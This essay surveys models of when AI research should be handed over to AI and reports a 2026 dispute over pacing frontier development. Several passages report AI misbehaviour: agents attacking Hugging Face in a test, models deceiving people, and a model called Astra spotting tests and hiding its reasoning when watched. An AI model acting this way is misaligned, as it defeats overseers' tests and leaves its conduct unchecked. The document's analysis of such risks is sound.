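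A strict test would exclude much of the past too. Nobody directed the spread of farming, and in Kremer's model, better technology before about 1800 mostly fed more people without making them richer. That growth at least let more people live, unlike growth devoted entirely to more computers for AI.

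## Would it be better for the handoff to come sooner or later?

More than 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that faster research might cure. If AI could do that research, delaying the handoff by a year would lead to many more deaths. But a handoff that went badly could kill everyone, or leave people with no say in what happened next. Whether a delay would be better depends partly on how much safer it would make the handoff, and partly on whether future generations count as much as people alive today.

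### Moving all of history forward

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the value of humanity's existence at each moment as a curve over time. The total value of the future is the area under the curve. Apart from preventing extinction, there are four simple ways to change the curve.

- An advancement shifts the curve to the left, so that everything happens, say, a year earlier.
- A speed-up squeezes the curve, so that humanity passes through every later stage faster.
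- A gain adds a fixed amount to the curve's height, for example because people saved a species that would otherwise have died out.
- An enhancement multiplies the height by a constant, as better values might.

Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, shows that advancing progress can do harm if it also brings forward the end of human history. Suppose a year of life is worth 1 unit now and will be worth 10 when human history ends. If all progress moves forward by a year and the end stays where it was, people skip a year worth 1 and gain a year worth about 10, so the total rises by about 9. If the end also comes a year earlier, they only skip the year worth 1, so the total falls by 1.

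If technology advanced sooner, an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI system would arrive sooner too, but an asteroid would still arrive on the same date. Ord thinks we know too little about how humanity will end to say whether advancing everything is good. Economists could avoid the problem by giving less weight to the distant future, but he finds that troubling because the case for progress would then depend on ignoring the people it would harm. He would rather advance some kinds of progress relative to others.

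If the handoff is coming anyway, faster human progress beforehand could change what follows, or only the date. If everything sped up together, including AI, safety research, laws and public understanding, people would reach the handoff in the same state as they otherwise would, only earlier. What followed would be much the same, although some people who would otherwise have died before the handoff might live to see it.

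Progress in a single field could matter more or less than that. Suppose AI will make research ten times as fast after the handoff. If engineers get a year ahead on batteries now and the handoff date doesn't change, later batteries will arrive only about five weeks earlier, because AI would have done that year's work in five weeks. An extra year of progress on making AI safe could matter far more, because people need it before they hand over the research. An extra year of progress on AI alone would leave them less prepared.

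### Jones's trade between growth and extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how long a society should keep using an AI technology that makes it richer but might destroy it. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. The society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Suppose every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the one before. Each additional year of AI then adds a benefit of 0.1, in units where a year of life at today's living standards is worth 6, a figure roughly implied by Americans' choices about risk. Each additional year also brings an expected loss of 1 per cent of the value of being alive, which is 0.06 at the start. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer. After 40 years, a year of life is worth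 10, so the expected loss has risen to 0.1 and equals the benefit. By then people are 55 times as rich as they were at the start, but they had a 33 per cent chance of not surviving that long.

If the risk were 2 per cent a year instead, the cost would start at 0.12, and the society should never use AI.

In the table, the risk stays at 1 per cent while the value of extra consumption varies. The last column applies the same values to a single gamble on infinite consumption, which is the singularity in the growth models. It assumes that consumption would otherwise stay at its current level.

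| Value of each doubling of consumption | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction | Highest risk worth taking for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the previous doubling | 40 | 55 times | 33% | Anything below 100% |
| Half the previous doubling | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% | 14% |
| A quarter of the previous doubling | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% | 8% |

When extra consumption loses value quickly, even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount to a life that is already good. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with a risk that builds up gradually. When extra consumption loses value that quickly, a planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI accelerates growth.

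Longer lives change this result, because each extra year of life doesn't become less valuable the way each extra car does. Suppose AI cut the yearly chance of dying from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If people also discount the future by 1 per cent a year, their remaining lives become a third more valuable, and a one-off extinction risk of up to 25 per cent would be worth taking even if nobody got any richer. Medical progress is therefore a stronger argument for haste than explosive growth.

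In Jones's model, society makes one decision for everyone and knows the risk. It also can't make AI safer by waiting, so the model is more useful for judging how much risk to accept than when to accept it.

### Hurrying through the dangerous period

*Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell arguing that faster growth could lower the total risk of extinction. Standing still is also dangerous if people already have weapons that could end civilisation, because the longer they stay at that level of technology, the more chances they have to use them.

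Suppose humanity faces a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction every year until it invents adequate defences, which will take 200 years at the current pace. The total risk is 33 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 100 years and the total falls to 18 per cent. Even if the faster pace raised the yearly risk to 0.3 per cent, the total would be only 26 per cent. Faster progress stops helping once the yearly risk doubles to 0.4 per cent.

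Aschenbrenner and Trammell also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have a better future to lose. Under the best policy, the yearly risk therefore rises with technology at first, then falls. Faster growth makes the safer period come sooner.

This argument is weaker for dangers that come from taking a step rather than from staying in one place. If each new invention has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the world, making a hundred of them in ten years is as dangerous as making them over a century. The handoff looks more like this kind of danger, because much of the risk comes from building a system that people can't control, whether they build it sooner or later. Hurrying would reduce the risk of a nuclear war in the meantime, but it would also leave less time to learn how to control AI. The argument also assumes that societies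 respond sensibly to danger, which people in the 2026 dispute doubt.

### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that every second's delay in settling other star systems loses an enormous number of possible lives. But he argued that for someone who counts every possible future life equally, reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Those star systems will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste less than 1 per cent of the opportunity, while extinction would waste all of it. On that view, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

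In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people who are already alive. They will all die without some medical breakthrough, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. In reply to the claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, he writes, "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*).

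People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds in rich countries, that average would rise to about 1,400 years. Their life expectancy would therefore be higher with superintelligence than without it, as long as the chance that it killed them immediately was below 97 per cent.

That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but people could also build it later. During each year of waiting, about 0.75 per cent of the population die. If safety research lowers the risk faster than that, waiting is worth it. The table gives the best delay if the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent. It leaves out the value of life before superintelligence and any discounting of the future. In the last column, the aim is humanity's long-run survival, so the harm from waiting is the chance of some other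 catastrophe, assumed to be 0.1 per cent a year, rather than individual deaths.

| Time for safety research to halve the risk | Best delay for people alive now | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 years | 7 years |
| 2 years | 6½ years | 12 years |
| 10 years | 10 years | 38 years |
| 50 years | none | 79 years |

People who agree on the facts about AI but disagree about whose lives matter can prefer handoff dates decades apart. Their preferences are closest when safety research is fast, because both sides then want a delay of a few years. If safety research is very slow, people alive now gain nothing by waiting for it.

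In Bostrom's models, the best course under many combinations of assumptions is to move quickly until AI is highly capable, then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If a treatment that slowed ageing could be developed without superintelligence, less would be lost by waiting, and he accepts that a delay of decades might then be justified.

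In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom didn't intend the paper as complete advice. According to a note at the top of the online version, he left out the view that gives priority to humanity's survival because the paper was already too long. In a comment that appears to be his, he adds that he would not argue that it is correct to consider only existing people.

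The narrower view may still describe the people making the decision. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity can rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more. If safety techniques made AI less risky, such people might deploy it sooner, so the techniques would not always reduce the total risk.

Much of the disagreement among Ord, Jones, Aschenbrenner and Trammell, and Bostrom is therefore about whether people who don't yet exist count, how much extra wealth is worth, and whether danger builds up with time or with each new invention. These questions aren't about AI itself. None of their models can be used to estimate how much safer a particular delay would make AI, which was the main question in 2026.

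### The argument over pace in 2026

More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools countries would need to deliberately limit the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, argue that slowing AI could delay new cures and cheap robot labour, so they prefer to prepare now for a possible slowdown, using policies that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small.

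Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling in September for companies to slow down the improvement of their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He thought that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

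Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023. He wrote that studying the dangers of advanced AI with the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study those problems directly.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. President Trump did not, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, describing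 the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

Some companies did slow down for a while. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release and had put its largest planned run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September, it again paused training and testing of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. The pauses didn't stop new releases for long. By early December, TheZvi, in *AI #197*, was reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

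On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, or how closely its behaviour matches what people intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay did not follow any security incident. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as it used to, six weeks now brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did at the old pace.

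Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Anthropic also kept releasing products and continued smaller research projects. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one group of models and moved its computers on to the next stage of training them. But Anthropic also took engineers off capabilities work during the delay. Dozens had moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

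Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Waits like these would lengthen what Ord calls the generation time. If a round of improvement now takes three months, a 14-day wait would slow the loop by about 13 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 40 to 50 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

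### Why companies rarely slow down alone

A company that holds back a model may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that no company therefore wants to slow down first, even if they all think a slowdown would be safer. OpenAI's safety framework allows it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without meeting those requirements.

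A careful company can also have a safety reason to keep going. Suppose it thinks the handoff has an 80 per cent chance of going well if it gets there first, and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone makes a bad outcome more likely. But if every company waited and the extra time raised both chances by ten points, the result would be better whoever came first. (Each company can believe that it is the careful one, of course, and they can't all be right.)

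In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full halt. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, TheZvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country. In TheZvi's view, Amodei's objection is about enforcement if he would, and if he wouldn't, he needs a much better argument that AI companies can build superintelligence safely.

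Enforcement would be difficult. The arms-control agreements that Amodei takes as a model limited missiles, which satellites could count. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible yardstick. Companies would have to show that they could monitor a model's behaviour before it passed an agreed level. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that OpenAI wants common standards so that a cautious company doesn't fall behind. Someone would still have to check the measurements, and a company could train a dangerous system in secret.

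### What people would have to do with the time

By the earlier arithmetic, a delay benefits people alive now only if it reduces the risk of catastrophe enough to outweigh the deaths during the wait. If the handoff has an 80 per cent chance of going well and 0.75 per cent of people die in each year of waiting, the reduction has to be at least about 0.6 percentage points for a year's delay, or about 0.07 points for six weeks. That is easy to achieve if safety research works at all, and the required reduction is smaller still for anyone who gives weight to future generations.

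The economic cost of a later handoff may also be smaller than expected. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis finding that workers used generative AI for only 5.7 per cent of their work hours in August 2025. Companies could spend years learning to use the systems they already have. That would do less for patients who need medical discoveries that today's AI can't make.

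Even a delay that does little harm is wasted if researchers don't use it to reduce the danger. Rodriguez describes two problems with OpenAI's Astra model that they could work on. Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, so good behaviour in the test proved little. It also wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading it. A delay would be valuable if researchers used it to develop tests that such a model couldn't recognise, or ways to inspect its reasoning that didn't depend on what it wrote. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists similar aims, including better testing and better interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models).

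Security also has to improve early in the delay. Otherwise, another company or government could steal the most advanced model and keep improving it while the original developer waited. Governments need time too, because the slow institutions that Forethought warns about would still limit them even if they had AI advisers.

A delay could achieve more just before the handoff than it would now, because researchers can learn more from a model that is nearly able to take over their work than from one far behind it, and can use it to speed up their own safety research. If AI made that research five times as fast, two months of waiting near the handoff would allow as much safety research as ten months of waiting now. But a company that saved its whole delay for the end would need a lead of at least two months, or rivals willing to stop at the same time. It would also need to recognise that the handoff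 was near before it happened. If the company kept buying chips while it waited, it would restart with far more computing power, and the handoff could then be faster and harder to control than if it had never stopped.
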